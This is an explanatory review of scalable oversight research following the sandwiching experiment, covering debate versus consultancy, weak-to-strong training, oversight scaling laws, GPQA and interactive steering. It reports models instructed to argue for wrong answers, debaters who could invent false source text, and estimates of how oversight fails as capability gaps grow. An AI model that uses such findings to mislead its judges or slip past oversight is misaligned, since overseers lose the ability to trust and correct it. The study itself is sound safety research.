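In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, wrote that researchers had not yet really faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves, because people could still understand what current models were doing by reviewing it directly. A more optimistic reader replied in the comments that each generation of models could help people supervise the next, and that the sandwiching experiment had already shown this working. This overstates what the experiment did, because participants had no trusted assistant to help them supervise a stronger model and worked only with the unreliable model itself.

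Another commenter replied that people with the model had probably beaten the model alone because people were still better at some of the skills involved, an advantage that would disappear once models were better at everything. This commenter was more impressed that people with the model had beaten unaided people, because it meant they had got knowledge from the model that they lacked themselves. A co-author of the reanalysis agreed that people and the model probably had complementary skills, on QuALITY as well as MMLU. In the first QuALITY transcript the co-author looked at, the model had quoted the right passage in support of the wrong answer, and the participant had read the passage and noticed the mistake.

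Even getting new knowledge out of a model may be easier now than it will be later. The sceptical commenter suspected that prompting works because models learn from text in which human experts answer questions correctly, so the right prompt can lead a model to answer as an expert would. No such text exists for questions beyond the best experts. MMLU and QuALITY cannot test whether prompting would still work on those questions, because people wrote both datasets' questions and already knew the answers.

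## How later research used and changed the design

Many papers cite Bowman and colleagues only for their description of the problem. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, estimate a model's accuracy using specialists who can only rule answers out, such as a cardiologist who can say that an illness is not a heart condition. Nobody in that study tries to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise cites the 2022 paper for the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Fewer studies use the sandwiching design, and those that do usually change the oversight method, the non-experts or the task.

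### Debate instead of chat

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a less knowledgeable judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the best way to win would be to tell the truth.

The first trials on QuALITY, both co-authored by Bowman, came out shortly before the sandwiching paper and were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used writers who had read a story to argue for either a right or a wrong answer and pick out passages to support it. Then 194 crowd workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They did best when they saw the passages without the arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*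 (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments and gave more carefully selected judges up to five minutes. These judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time with the passages alone and 72.2 per cent after reading both rounds of argument, but the difference was not significant.

Judges in both studies could search the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, withheld the story from judges, who saw only the arguments and short quotations that the interface had verified. They called this a variant of sandwiching. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, who stood in for future AI systems. For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74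 per cent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers did not add consultancy until four months after the debates began, so the two sets of sessions differed in more than their format.

Judges also gave a probability for each answer. Their score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability they assigned to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. A judge who put 50 per cent on each answer and asked for no extra rounds would score −1, which is better than the consultancy average. The penalty for extra rounds lowered that average by at most about 0.2. Without it, the average would still have been slightly below −1, even though judges in consultancies were right 74 per cent of the time, because the logarithm heavily penalises judges who are confident and wrong.

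When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate had no advantage over consultancy. One reason was that GPT-4 was worse than people at misleading judges. When the adviser in a consultancy argued for a wrong answer, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if the adviser was GPT-4, compared with 60 per cent if it was a person.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both experiments, which used only two-choice questions from QuALITY.

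| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge with no adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People | People | 84 | 74 | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | 78 | 80 | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 76 | 54 | 48 |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Human judges of debates were also more likely to be right when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgements made with at least 75 per cent confidence, they retained 65 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of those answers were right. In the 2022 chat experiment, filtering the pooled answers by confidence had raised accuracy by only two or three points.

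These results depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Many questions about science or policy have no single source text to quote from.

Michael and colleagues also noted that their judges started with no strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

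### Advisers that choose their own side

Consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge accepts the adviser's answer 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then (0.90 + 0.40)/2, or 65 per cent. In open consultancy, which is closer to how people use chatbots, the adviser argues for the answer it believes. If that answer is right 84 per cent of the time, the same judge's accuracy is 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.40, or 82 per cent.

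*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared debate, consultancy and a judge working alone on nine sets of questions, including MMLU and QuALITY. It describes the chat method of the 2022 experiment as similar to open consultancy. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task. It also beat the judge working alone when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, except with the weakest judge. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all.

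In open consultancy, judges mostly went along with the adviser whether it was right or wrong. In debate, an opposing adviser made judges much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat more likely to reject right ones. When only the advisers had the article, open consultancy produced more right answers overall than debate. But if the judge's decisions are used to train the model, each wrong answer the judge accepts rewards a mistake. Kenton and colleagues therefore saw debate as the more promising method, though they did not train any models with it.

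*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a 2024 paper on trained debaters, compares debate with double consultancy, another demanding baseline, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer. On the harder questions, judges were right 56.7 per cent of the time with one consultant, 62.0 per cent with two and 65.7 per cent with debate. More than half of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides, and the rest came from letting the sides answer each other.

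Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debate against open consultancy with newer models. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate raised the judges' scores by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made almost no difference in the other two. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.)

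In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and suggested trying three nodes with a total of three. The judge worked through that case and found the error. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first message.

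### Evidence instead of opinions

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied which kinds of help improve human fact-checking of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for the average person. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right on only 60.5 per cent, while a majority vote of people was right on 71.3 per cent. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

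The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI assistance on the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group of people. Only one raised accuracy significantly. People who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for people with no help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing people opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, did not help.

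A larger group with the same search results and quotations reached 84.5 per cent by majority vote, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. The 280 sentences are about 15 per cent of the total, so a gain of 24 points on them adds about 3.5 points overall. Using the AI's confidence to decide who answers is a kind of deference strategy that does not require people to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. It works only while people do better than the AI on some questions.

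In a later round, people who had become better at the task with practice no longer benefited from the quotations, and seeing the AI's full output made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as people's skills change. A single sandwiching experiment with inexperienced participants could therefore lead researchers to choose a method that makes experienced participants less accurate.

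### A weaker model in the non-expert's place

Sandwiching experiments with people are slow. In 2022 Bowman suggested replacing the non-expert with a deliberately weakened language model, an approach he called artificial sandwiching. Researchers could then test a new method in hours instead of weeks, on any task the weaker model couldn't do alone.

The drawback is that two versions of the same model may have no conflicting aims. If they differ only in ability, the weaker one should ask the stronger one for the answer and accept it, which doesn't test oversight. Researchers can create a conflict by telling the stronger model to argue for a wrong answer, but this limits them to methods such as debate. They also learn nothing about working with real people. One early objection was that choosing between given answers leaves out the interesting part of sandwiching, which is getting a person's goals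 across to a more competent model.

Kenton and colleagues used only models as judges, to save money and time. Doing so can overstate debate's value for human judges. In the 2024 results in the table, debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points with model judges but only 10 with people, who judged consultancies far more accurately than the models did.

In a related line of research, a weaker model trains a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels, which provided the upper reference point that the 2022 sandwiching experiment lacked. If the small model scores 60 per cent, and the large model scores 75 per cent when trained on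 the small model's labels and 90 per cent when trained on correct ones, the weak supervision has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

GPT-4 often performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor, with an extra training term that let it rely on its own confident answers. But the supervisor's mistakes were those of a small model. A strong model might ignore these more easily than people's systematic mistakes, which it has learned to predict from human writing.

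### How fast oversight weakens

Most of these experiments look at one or two differences in ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure how the chance that oversight succeeds changes as the difference grows. They set models against each other in four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for a backdoor hidden in code, and a simulated war game. They measured ability in Elo points, which are also used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points higher should win about 91 per cent of the time.

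At a gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the backdoor search and 9.4 per cent in the war game. These estimates allow for a chain of overseers in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one. They come from curves fitted to the games, and each game defines success differently, so the differences between the rates don't measure how much safer one method is than another. The estimates do suggest that a method that works across a small gap can fail across a larger one, which a sandwiching experiment with a single model cannot show.

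### Harder questions and missing experts

MMLU was a poor test of sandwiching because unaided people did about as well as the model. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues, including Bowman, published GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered 65 per cent correctly. Non-experts who had or were studying for doctorates in other fields scored 34 per cent, despite having web access and spending an average of more than half an hour on each question. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The best GPT-4 result was 39 per cent, which placed the model between the two groups, as the design requires.

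In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had scored 78 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA on which the experts OpenAI recruited scored about 70 per cent. The same model scored about 92 per cent on MMLU, slightly above the 90 per cent estimated for experts. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had scored 91.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than that.

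Once a model outperforms the experts, they can no longer serve as the upper layer of the sandwich. Researchers can still mark the answers, because an answer key checked by several specialists is more reliable than one specialist working alone. But a person who accepted every answer from Gemini 3 Pro would score about 92 per cent on GPQA Diamond, so even perfect oversight could add only about eight points. Some of those points may also reflect mistakes in the key rather than in the model's answers. Researchers can create more room for improvement by using an older model, but then they aren't testing oversight of current models. They can also tell a new model to mislead, but this replaces its natural mistakes with deliberate ones.

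### Steering a model towards what a person wants

Researchers can also get around the shortage of experts by choosing a task on which the user has the final say. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, explicitly adopted the sandwiching protocol and applied it to planning websites. The non-expert knows what the site should do but cannot write a professional specification. Their system breaks the job into small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them, with "don't care" and "don't know" also allowed as answers. It revises its remaining questions after each set of answers. They measured success by the share of the user's requirements that appeared in the finished document.

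When GPT-5 wrote the documents, they met 67 per cent of the requirements, compared with 50 per cent after ordinary conversation. The figures were 62 and 57 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 55 and 36 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's headline improvement of 54 per cent comes from the Gemini figures. However, Gemini met 46 per cent of the requirements with no conversation, which was better than it did after ordinary conversation, and the improvement over that figure is about 19 per cent.

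This is close to the problem of conveying goals that artificial sandwiching left out, but models played most of the human roles here too. In the main experiment of 37 cases, one model wrote the requirements from information about real websites, another simulated the user, and a third graded the result. Only one real non-expert took part, working through ten cases. The simulated user also had the complete list of requirements, whereas real users often discover what they want only after seeing a result that isn't right.

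### Use in practice

In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code, and said it was starting to use similar models to help the people who rate its models' outputs for RLHF. This is the closest thing to practical use that a leading AI company has described. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

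*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that people may become unable to keep up with the amount of code AI writes long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Sandwiching experiments do not test whether people can keep up with this amount, because they give people minutes or hours to examine one answer. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Some labs may be using such methods without having said so, since they publish few details of how they train and check their models.
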